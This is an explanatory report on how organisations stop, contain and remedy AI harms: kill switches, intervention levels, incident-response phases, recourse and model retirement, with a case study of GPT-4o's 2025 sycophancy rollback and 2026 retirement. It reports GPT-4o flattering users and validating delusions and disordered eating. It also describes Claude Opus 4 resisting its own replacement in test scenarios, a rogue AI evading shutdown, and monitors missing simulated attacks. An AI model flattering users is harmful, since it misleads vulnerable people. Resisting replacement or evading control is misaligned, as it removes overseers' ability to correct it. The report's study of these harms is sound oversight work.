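# How organisations stop, respond to and remedy AI harms: kill switches, incident response and recourse

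## What the measures are and how to tell whether they work

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give dangerous advice, reject a valid insurance claim, produce an illegal image or drive into somebody. Whoever runs it must then stop the system, or the part at fault, find out what happened and repair it. They must also tell customers, and sometimes regulators, and put things right for the people it harmed. Engineers, computer-security staff and lawyers each developed some of these practices long before AI, so the vocabulary mixes terms from all three fields.

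### Stopping a system

A kill switch is any prepared means of quickly stopping an AI system, or part of it, whether in software, in the network or in hardware. The idea comes from industrial safety. *AI Kill Switches* (Ji, Feldgoise and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where safety systems halt a process under hazardous conditions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adds nuclear reactors, financial markets and lifts. It also describes the Andon cord, which any worker on Toyota's production line can use to pause the line without finding a manager first.

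Stopping a system can itself cause harm. An assembly line can usually be stopped safely, but a car that stops in a motorway lane might hurt someone. Engineers therefore choose a safe state in advance, a condition the system can be left in after a stop without causing further harm. For a language model that helps to run an emergency service, the safe state may involve handing its work to an older model or a human operator.

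Rollback and suspension are less drastic than an outright stop, while decommissioning is more final. Rollback replaces a faulty version of a system with an earlier one. It helps only if the newer version introduced the fault and the older one still runs. Suspension withdraws a system or feature from use but allows for its return. Decommissioning is the planned, permanent retirement of a system, including its data, its records and the services that depend on it.

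Which of these measures an organisation can take depends on whether it develops the model or deploys it in a product or service. A bank that runs its customer chatbot on another company's model can switch off the chatbot but cannot roll back the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes the same distinction. Deployers can disable an application or cut a compromised connection. Model providers can revoke access to the programming interface through which other software calls the model, freeze fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), or return to a saved version they know is safe.

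### Responding to an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or use causes harm or comes close to it. What counts as close depends on the definition. The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, a template for public agencies, counts a near harm only if the damage was prevented by an outside factor that nobody had put in place for that purpose. Under this definition, a dangerous answer caught by an output filter is not an incident. An agency that wants to know how often its filters prevent harm would need a wider definition.

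Incident response is the organised work of detecting, containing, investigating, repairing and learning from an incident. It developed in computer security, where responders usually face an attacker, but AI incidents often involve none. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a presentation from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves US intelligence agencies, reports an analysis of 169 publicly known AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, of which 95% were unintentional. A procedure designed only to expel intruders would have missed nearly all of them, though the sample ends before chatbots came into wide public use, and deliberate misuse may well make up a larger share of incidents now. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separate treatment for attacks on an AI system, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data, and for harm from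 a system's misuse or malfunction. Raunak and Cihon both work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which in May 2026 was still planning its guidance on each.

NIST's general guide to security incidents, in its 2012 edition, drew the response as a circle of four phases. Most incidents then were narrow, and a team could finish with one in a day or two. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025), in *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, replaced the circle because recovery now often takes weeks or months, and because organisations should act on lessons as they find them rather than at the end. Much AI guidance keeps the older phases all the same, since they are easy to rehearse. The San José template has five, and so does the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), the work of an industry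 group:

1. Preparation. The organisation lists its models with an owner for each, decides who may do what, writes step-by-step playbooks and practises them.
2. Detection and analysis. Staff watch for odd behaviour, take in complaints and judge how serious each case is.
3. Containment. They take the first steps that stop the incident from spreading, before they know its cause: disabling a tool, rolling back, blocking some inputs, putting a human check in front of risky outputs.
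4. Repair and recovery. They look for the cause, retrain or patch the model, and test it before it returns to use.
5. Review. They reconstruct the timeline without hunting for someone to blame, and give each correction an owner and a deadline.

Preparation includes deciding who may shut a system down. Nelson and colleagues want the policy to name the roles with authority to disconnect or shut down equipment, and they note that leaders may reserve the decision for themselves when the service is critical. The Coalition for Secure AI gives a sample division of duties for taking a model offline. An incident commander is accountable for the decision, an engineer carries it out, lawyers advise and communications staff are informed. Consulting lawyers is sensible but takes time, and it can take much longer at night or on a public holiday. Preparation is now also a legal matter in some places. California's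 SB 53, for example, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents.

### Containment before the cause is known

Responders can usually reproduce a failure in ordinary software, find the defect and patch it. Microsoft's security team explains why this process is unreliable for AI. A model may respond differently to the same request tomorrow, and the fault may lie in an interaction between training data, later fine-tuning, the user's words and the documents the system looked up. Investigators may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating a single defect. Meanwhile, the system keeps producing output far faster than anyone can read it.

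Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before anyone deploys it, because understanding the cause of an incident can take weeks. The plan is a simple document that describes what to do with the system in the meantime, such as keeping it on with a filter, running it for only some customers, going back to an earlier version, or turning it off. Without a plan, whoever is on duty has to decide.

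Microsoft responds to incidents in stages. Within the first hour, the team tries to reduce active harm by blocking known bad inputs, adding filters or restricting access. Over the next 24 hours, it extends those blocks to thousands of related items, largely through automation. Changes to the model or to the classifiers that screen its output come later and have no fixed deadline. The team must also monitor the system after each stage, because one clean test proves little when a system's answers vary.

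The City of San José lists what to weigh when deciding how drastic the first step should be: the damage to public services, the need to preserve evidence, the time and staff a measure takes, whether it contains the incident fully or in part, and how long it must hold. A workaround that must last four hours can be cruder than one that must last two weeks. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) warns that an organisation that can switch its system off, but cannot see which part is misbehaving, will tend to switch off too much. Better logs therefore help an organisation switch off less of the system. They also conflict with privacy, since many AI services deliberately keep few records of what users typed, and Microsoft advises organisations to settle that conflict before an incident happens.

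The one exception to containing first arises when a human attacker is involved, because an immediate block alerts the attacker that the defenders have noticed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that security analysts sometimes hold back to learn who the intruder is and what they want. This makes sense only while the intruder is doing little damage, and it doesn't apply to malfunctions, where there is no attacker to alert.

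### Where to make the cut

"Switch it off" can refer to anything from one reply to a whole building. Ji and colleagues sort the possibilities into intervention levels and call whoever has technical control at a level its intervention owner. That owner need not be the developer. Seven levels cover most of what organisations do or propose:

| Level | Who can act | What else stops |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Deployer or developer, usually through an automatic filter | Nothing beyond one answer or action |
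| Session | Deployer or developer | The rest of one conversation or task |
| Account | Whichever company runs the accounts | Everything that customer does with the system, including services it sells to others |
| Model | Developer, or a cloud company that hosts the model | Every product that relies on that version and has no fallback |
| Network | Network administrators, cloud companies, internet providers | Traffic from one address, or from a whole section of a network |
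| Data centre | The data centre's operator | All other work in the building, most of it unrelated |
| Chip | The hardware's operator; under some proposals, also a licensing body | One chip's share of the work, or every chip without a valid licence |

Products already exist for the measures in the upper rows. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. An operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to work. The measures in the last row are mostly proposals. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches in chips and limits on the connections between chips among the controls a data centre could have. Axios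 also mentions a 2024 plan from the Center for a New American Security for chips that would run only with a valid operating licence. Versions of this technology exist, but they would need hardening against people determined to get round them.

Measures that act deeper in an AI system, such as on its hardware, can have narrower effects than those that act closer to the user. Disconnecting a single chip disrupts far less than withdrawing a popular model, and a network block can cover one address or thousands. A large AI system runs on many machines at once, so there is usually no single switch that turns it off. Ji and colleagues suggest that anyone about to order a stop should first establish where the incident is coming from, the least disruptive measure that would end it, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is using a paid account,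 the company can easily stop them by closing it. If an agent has left its test environment without the deployer noticing, stopping it may require several measures by several owners, and someone has to find those owners' contact details.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework for catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as automated systems that drive each other into a spiral, from cases in which an AI works against its operators. Accidents suit automatic circuit-breakers like those that pause stock markets, which trip and reset quickly. An adversarial AI adapts, so stopping it calls for deliberate steps under proper authority, from isolating particular systems, through shutting down networks and computing, to cutting electrical power. The collateral damage rises steeply with each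 step, and a long power cut would affect people on life-support equipment. If operators restore service while the AI survives on a forgotten device, they have to start again. The framework is only a plan, with no real case behind it, but its central trade-off between speed and deliberation also arises in much smaller incidents. Some lawmakers want governments to be able to order such stops. TechTarget reports that a bill in the US Congress, the AI Kill Switch Act, covers throttling and suspension as well as shutdown.

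### The 2023 list of deployment corrections

Much of this graded approach was already in the 2023 paper by O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Its subject is frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The argument starts from the limits of testing. Some dangers appear only in contact with real users and other systems, and a model can gain abilities after release, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to instruct it. Developers therefore need corrections that they can apply to a model already in use. The paper groups them under five headings:

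- Users: block particular people or groups, or keep a list of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
- Frequency: cap the number of prompts, of calls to other software, of end users or of applications.
- Capabilities: shorten the amount of text the model can take in at once, reset sessions, withdraw fine-tuning, filter outputs, or limit how far the model may act alone.
- Uses: forbid high-stakes applications, cut off tools such as web browsing, or offer narrower versions of the model.
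- Shutdown: withdraw the model from the market, cut power to the machines, destroy the model and its data, or bar its return until an independent review approves it.

One of the paper's invented scenarios shows how these combine. A company raises the number of prompts that customers may send each hour. Users discover that this makes long-running autonomous agents practical, and soon some agents are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company leaves the model on but restores the old cap for everyone except safety-critical customers on a list it had already prepared. It tells customers and government agencies, spends months tracking down the culprits, and then lifts the cap.

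The scenario works because the list was prepared in advance. O'Brien and colleagues emphasise this kind of preparation most: fallbacks that the developer and its customers agree on beforehand, contract terms that permit a correction, and written thresholds that trigger one. They do not settle who should have the authority to order a correction, but they set out the options. Automatic triggers suit harms that are complete within seconds, such as the release of instructions for making a pathogen. People have to handle cases that the thresholds do not cover. Organisations can also spread authority among several people, on the model of the Andon cord, so that one reluctant executive cannot block a stop.

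Most of these corrections become unenforceable once anyone can download the model, because they depend on the developer controlling access to it. A developer that shuts down a model also loses money, reputation and customers, who may move to a less careful competitor. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing that generated false information, after three days in 2022. O'Brien and colleagues were cautious about drawing lessons from these quick withdrawals, because neither system had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it. They expected companies to hesitate more once businesses did.

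### Recourse for the people already harmed

Stopping a system prevents further harm but does not remedy harm already done. Recourse lets an affected person have a decision or harm reviewed and corrected or compensated. It follows the model of administrative appeal, in which a person refused a benefit or licence can ask the authority to reconsider, and can then take the matter to a reviewer who had no part in the refusal.

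*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains why recourse deserves as much attention as kill switches. When society relies on responding to harm instead of preventing it, the victims bear the harm first. They then have to seek compensation through a process that may be slow, expensive and uncertain, and many are poorly placed to do so.

The usual statistic for appeals is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the review reverses. A high rate is good evidence that the original decisions were bad, at least among those that people contested, but it does not show how many of the people wronged got a remedy. Suppose that a system wrongly refuses 1,000 people, that 50 of them appeal and that 45 win. The overturn rate is 90%, but only 4.5% of the people wronged have had their decision corrected.

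### Measuring a response

Five measures make very different responses comparable. Time to detect runs from the start of an incident to its discovery. Time to contain runs from discovery to the end of the harmful behaviour. Time to decide is the part of that period before the order to act, and it is worth measuring separately because it depends more on people and procedures than on technology. Collateral disruption is the amount of legitimate use that the stop interrupts. The share of affected people whose harm is put right measures what recourse achieves.

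The delays translate directly into harm. If a system produces a steady number of harmful outputs each day, then

total harm = harmful outputs per day × (days to detect + days to contain)

A hypothetical chatbot gives 2,000 harmful answers a day. Its company takes ten days to notice, four to decide what to do and two to do it. Time to contain, counted from when the company notices, is six days, and the whole episode lasts sixteen.

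| Change | Detect | Decide | Carry out | Total days | Harmful answers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 32,000 | – |
| Halve detection | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 22,000 | 31% |
| Halve decision | 10 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 28,000 | 13% |
| Halve carrying out | 10 | 4 | 1 | 15 | 30,000 | 6% |
| Halve all three | 5 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 16,000 | 50% |

Detection is the longest delay here, so halving it gains the most. A faster off switch, which is what most people picture as a "kill switch", gains the least. The order depends on the length of each delay. A company that learns of a problem within an hour but then argues about it for a month would gain the most from deciding faster.

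Suppose the same company has a short-term containment plan, and on the day of discovery it turns on a crude filter that stops four in five harmful answers. The first ten days still produce 20,000 harmful answers, but the next six produce 400 a day, or 2,400, for a total of 22,400. That is almost as good as halving the time to detect, and the company can do it without understanding the fault.

Assuming a steady rate is a simplification, and it underestimates harm that spreads. If the daily number of harmful answers starts at 2,000 and doubles every four days, the total reaches about 35,000 after eight days and 173,000 after sixteen. Halving the delay from sixteen days to eight would therefore prevent about four fifths of the harm. The formula also counts every harmful answer equally, which is reasonable when the errors are wrong opening hours but makes no sense when some answers are instructions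 that lead to a death.

Acting quickly can disrupt harmless use, and the fourth measure records that disruption. If the chatbot gives 200,000 answers a day, withdrawing it blocks 198,000 harmless answers for each day it stays off. If every harmful answer comes from one feature that produces 10,000 answers a day, suspending only that feature blocks 8,000 harmless answers a day and prevents the same amount of harm. OpenAI has accepted some needless pauses in exchange for faster decisions. According to Axios, its responders must pause an AI agent's suspicious activity unless they can identify the alarm as false within 30 minutes.

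Outsiders should be most cautious about the time to detect. An incident that nobody discovers has no detection time, so an average over known incidents comes out too short. The share of incidents that go undiscovered may be large. Axios cites Anthropic's own figures for a test with 40 simulated attacks, in which the company's automated monitoring missed half of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time. The organisation also holds the records that show when the trouble began. Without them, an observer can usually date only the first public complaint and the company's announcement, and the interval between the two leaves out any harm that came before the complaint.

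## Rolling back and retiring a chatbot model: GPT-4o, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI published a short account on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May, so outsiders can date most of the steps. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, despite protests from users who had grown attached to it.

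### The April 2025 update

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, and by spring 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes these updates. Engineers first train the model on examples of ideal answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Teams test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model.

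The April update combined changes to the handling of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose training scores each answer for quality (the primary signal) and for user approval, then adds the two scores using fixed weights.

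| Answer | Quality | Approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if it counts for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The flattering answer wins once approval counts for more than about 31% of the total. Suppose two teams each propose a change that raises approval's share by eight points. Either change alone takes it from 20% to 28%, and the frank answer still wins, but both together take it to 36%, and the model learns to flatter.

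OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before launch. Its offline evaluations, which are automated tests on stored questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company tracked their reactions. But this was weak evidence that the model was sound, because OpenAI's A/B tests rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model to earn better ones. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

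OpenAI had no test for flattery, even though it had already written down that its models should not flatter. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, has an entire section on the subject.

Managers then weighed the testers' doubts against the favourable numbers and chose to launch, which OpenAI later called "the wrong call". A New York Times investigation, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, gives a less flattering account. According to Slashdot's summary of it, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Both accounts give the same order of events, but they differ on how clear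 the warning was and on whether the company was looking at what users liked or at how often they returned.

### Five days from release to rollback

The update reached some users on Thursday 24 April and the rest on Friday. Complaints spread on social media the same week. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a user who begged ChatGPT to stop after it praised a remark as "deep as hell". Other answers were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a case from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

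OpenAI monitored the update over the weekend and by Sunday had decided that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. The change needed no retraining and, by the company's account, removed much of the problem. On Monday OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users had the old version back by Tuesday 29 April, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would get it later that day.

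OpenAI took about three days from the first release to detect the problem and about two more to contain it. That is quick for a service that 500 million people used each week. It helped that the earlier version still ran and that OpenAI controlled every copy in use. The prompt change also improved the answers before the rollback finished. OpenAI did not publish a count of harmful answers, so outsiders cannot work out how much harm either step prevented.

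The prompt change also made it harder for outsiders to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt before and after the rollback, and pointed to differences that might explain the flattery. But OpenAI had edited the prompt to fix the problem, so the two versions would differ even if training had caused all of the flattery.

Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good postmortem after a service outage. The second account also contains promises. OpenAI said that it would:

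- treat problems such as deception or an unreliable personality as grounds to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good;
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- in some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch;
- announce even subtle updates, together with their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest to check. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, but by February 2026 its *Model Release Notes* listed a modest improvement in one model's response style. Outsiders have no comparable way to check whether OpenAI has since stopped a launch because of a tester's doubts.

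### Ratings as a cause, complaints as an alarm

User feedback helped cause the fault and then helped expose it. Someone who presses a thumbs-up button is judging a single answer, usually within seconds of reading it, whereas the people who complained online were judging a change in the model, and many of them had used the earlier version and could compare. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

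Ratings are still useful. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and a sudden run of them can reveal a broken feature. But ratings are much worse at revealing answers that users like but that harm them. Someone with a delusion may be delighted to hear that they are right and rate the answer highly.

Averages also hide rare harms. Suppose users rate a million answers a week and approve of 80%. A new version flatters them, and approval rises to 84%, but 100 of the million answers encourage someone to stop eating or stop taking a medicine. Even if users changed all 100 ratings from thumbs-up to thumbs-down, approval would fall by only 0.01 percentage points, while the flattery raised it by four. A company that watched only the approval rate would conclude the update had gone well.

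A feedback button can serve as a safety channel only if somebody looks for the exceptions. This means reading written complaints individually, letting users report an answer as dangerous rather than unhelpful, and checking later whether people still think the advice was good. It also means keeping some measure out of training, because once a company rewards a model for high ratings, a rise in ratings is no longer independent evidence that the model has improved.

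Public complaints worked in April because the change was sudden and easy to mock. If the model had become just as flattering gradually over a year, fewer people would have clearly remembered how it behaved before, and the people most affected might have been the last to object.

### Harm outside the five days

The three days taken to detect the fault are counted only from the April update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that in March Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations predated the update, so withdrawing it could not remove whatever had produced them.

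The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The true number may be higher, because journalists can find only cases that somebody reports. However, a crisis during a conversation does not prove that the conversation caused it.

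On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. *Remember Who Did What*, a Japanese-language website that tracks such cases and draws here on an Associated Press report, lists them as ongoing. OpenAI called the cases deeply distressing and said it was studying the complaints. The allegation concerns the model's original release, so the April 2025 rollback does not address it.

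More lawsuits followed after OpenAI retired the model. Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, announced three in October 2026, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued over a schedule that ChatGPT had allegedly designed for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. She died in 2026, when nearly all users had moved to newer models, so the alleged danger may not have been limited to GPT-4o. These families are seeking recourse through the courts, and the plaintiffs who filed in November 2025 are still waiting for a result more than a year later.

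### The first removal, August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it the default in ChatGPT. During the launch demonstration, staff had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. The company removed GPT-4o for most users without warning, although it had promised three months earlier to announce even subtle changes.

Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told Altman that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers only, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). It could do this quickly because it was still running GPT-4o for software developers, who use its models through a programming interface (API).

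Around the same time, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and said that ChatGPT would soon stop giving direct answers to questions such as whether to leave a partner. Willison passed on another writer's point that this was ethically complicated, because ChatGPT should be more careful with such questions, but people who already relied on it for advice could find the sudden loss painful. The users most at risk from the model might also be hurt most by its removal.

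In September OpenAI tried a narrower measure, under which ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation if it turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. GPT-4o remained available for tasks such as writing a story or planning a holiday, but was taken out of the conversations that worried the company. Many of the model's supporters resented the switching, and demands to end such interventions became a regular theme of the protest.

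### The final withdrawal, February 2026

After the August protest, Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave 15 days' notice that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, along with several other models. It explained that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

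If that percentage covers everyone who used ChatGPT, it includes free users, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, so it understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it. Even if ChatGPT had only 100 million daily users, which is probably too low, 0.1% would be 100,000 people.

OpenAI automatically moved old conversations and custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks, to newer models. Business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Some users had to adjust twice, because on 11 March OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT, one of the models that had benefited from feedback about GPT-4o, according to its January notice.

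### What users said they had lost

Two studies of posts on X describe the protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One user ran a creative business with GPT-4o as a "partner" and called its sudden loss a huge blow.

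Lai also found that 27.7% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of other posts. The share was 51.6% among the 31 posts that used the most coercive terms, such as "forced". Expressions of grief showed no such pattern. Lai infers that imposing the change on users helped turn private disappointment into collective protest. This is plausible, but complaints about lost choice and claims to a right to choose overlap in meaning, so some correlation was to be expected. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

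Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the final retirement. About 27,600 posts made a specific demand:

| Demand | Share of posts with a demand |
|---|---|
| Explanation and accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Continued or restored access to GPT-4o | 42% |
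| An end to interventions in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Fair notice, migration time and replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or another specific remedy | 1% |

A post could contain more than one demand. GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, sorted the posts. Wu has so far checked only how well it classified users' reasons, using 200 posts and one human coder, so the percentages for demands could change. However, requests for compensation were so rare that a moderate error rate would hardly affect the overall result. The protesters mostly wanted the model back and an explanation, while the plaintiffs in the lawsuits wanted OpenAI held responsible for releasing it.

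Neither study can show how typical these users were, since people who accepted the change had little reason to post under the hashtag. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, quotes people in both languages who mourned the model as a friend or companion.

Users often complained that the newer models were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested this clinically across several generations of GPT models and found that empathy was not what had changed. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to oppose its removal. On this view, the strength of the protest was evidence of a safety problem. That may be true of some users, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because others objected to losing a tool they had built their work around.

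### What orderly decommissioning requires

A published standard exists for the orderly retirement of AI systems, though it applies to government agencies and not to companies like OpenAI. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released a technical standard for public-sector AI on 31 July 2025, a week before the first removal of GPT-4o. Under its final part, *Decommission*, an agency has to work through these steps:

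1. Define the scope. The plan names the components to shut down, disable or reuse, and gives the reason.
2. Analyse the impact. Staff find out who and what depends on the system, what could go wrong, and which alternatives would keep the service going.
3. Tell the people affected. They learn the schedule, the reasons and the likely effects, and get help with the alternatives.
4. Keep the records. The agency preserves whatever it needs for later audits and inquiries, including records of the retirement itself.
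5. Shut down and clean up. Technicians disable and wipe dedicated machines, end cloud services and reconfigure any shared equipment.
6. Finish the documentation and reporting.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 40*, which sets out the first three steps, also asks agencies to consider reviewing what the system did well and badly. An addendum for AI agents adds their processes, memory, tools and logs to what an agency must remove or reuse. An agency that wipes an agent's logs before copying the relevant ones may destroy evidence that a later inquiry needs.

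OpenAI's August 2025 removal of GPT-4o would have failed at least the standard's notice requirement. An impact analysis might also have shown how many people relied on the model's style, which OpenAI says it learned only after removing it. The February 2026 retirement came much closer to meeting the standard, because OpenAI gave reasons, a date and replacements, and allowed organisations extra time. The standard sets no minimum notice period, so whether 15 days was enough is a matter of judgement. It is also slightly unclear how binding the standard is, since its text says that agencies "must" meet these criteria, while the announcement says that they are "encouraged" to begin applying it.

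The standard also covers systems that an agency buys from a supplier. A department that builds a service on a commercial model has to complete its impact analysis, test a replacement and notify the public within the time the supplier allows.

### How laboratories retire models

OpenAI generally gives developers who pay for its models through the API more notice before removing a model than it gives ChatGPT users. The notice period starts when OpenAI deprecates the model, which means announcing the date it will shut down.

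| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice | Shutdown | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | None | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 |
| The chat version of GPT-4o in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 |
| Fixed versions of GPT-4o in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 |
| GPT-5 in the API | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 |

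As of late 2026, OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants. For previews, which it advises businesses not to rely on, it may give as little as two weeks. ChatGPT users got about as much notice for GPT-4o as developers get for a preview. The fixed versions of GPT-4o in the API are getting three months, half of what the policy appears to require. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI cites neither in its notice. In a thread from 30 October on OpenAI's community forum, a poster complains that the shutdown comes "without required notice".

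OpenAI recommends a replacement for each model to developers and advises them to run typical requests through the old and new models to compare the answers, speed and cost. In some cases, a customer can arrange dedicated capacity to keep an old model running. These arrangements suit software with a technical team behind it, but they are of little use to someone who uses ChatGPT for personal conversation.

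Retiring the model also limits outside research. Wu notes that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later GPT-4o used in ChatGPT. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, before the 2025 updates, and OpenAI removed the chat version from its API in February 2026. Outside researchers therefore have no official public version for testing the model people were talking to in spring 2025.

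Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has made the most explicit promises about what happens after a model is retired. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), it promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a company that keeps them can run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and file a report on its deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other laboratories.

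Anthropic gives four reasons. Some users value a particular model, and researchers can still learn from old ones. More speculatively, models might have interests that deserve moral consideration. The fourth reason is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other option, sometimes misbehaved to prevent it. Anthropic hopes that models will have less cause to resist if retirement is not final.

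Storing a model's weights costs little, but the cost of keeping models available to users rises roughly in line with the number of models. A company may therefore preserve a model that nobody outside the company can use, which would not satisfy the protesters who wanted access to GPT-4o. Anthropic has gone further with Claude Opus 3. It retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chatbot, and to developers on request, as Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains. It also gave the model a newsletter for weekly essays, after Opus 3 said in its interview that it wanted to share its reflections. The company has not promised the same for other models.

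These commitments concern planned retirements, unlike the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. They may be unwise for a model that turns out to be dangerous. *On model weight preservation* argues that Anthropic should break its promise if a model has a severe capability for building biological weapons, because as long as the weights exist, an outsider could steal them or the AI could copy itself out. The 2023 list of deployment corrections included destroying the model and its data for much the same reason. Destruction would also remove the best evidence of what the model could do. Anthropic's published commitment has no exception that says who would decide whether to destroy a model.

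## Restricting a harmful feature: Grok's sexualised images, 2026

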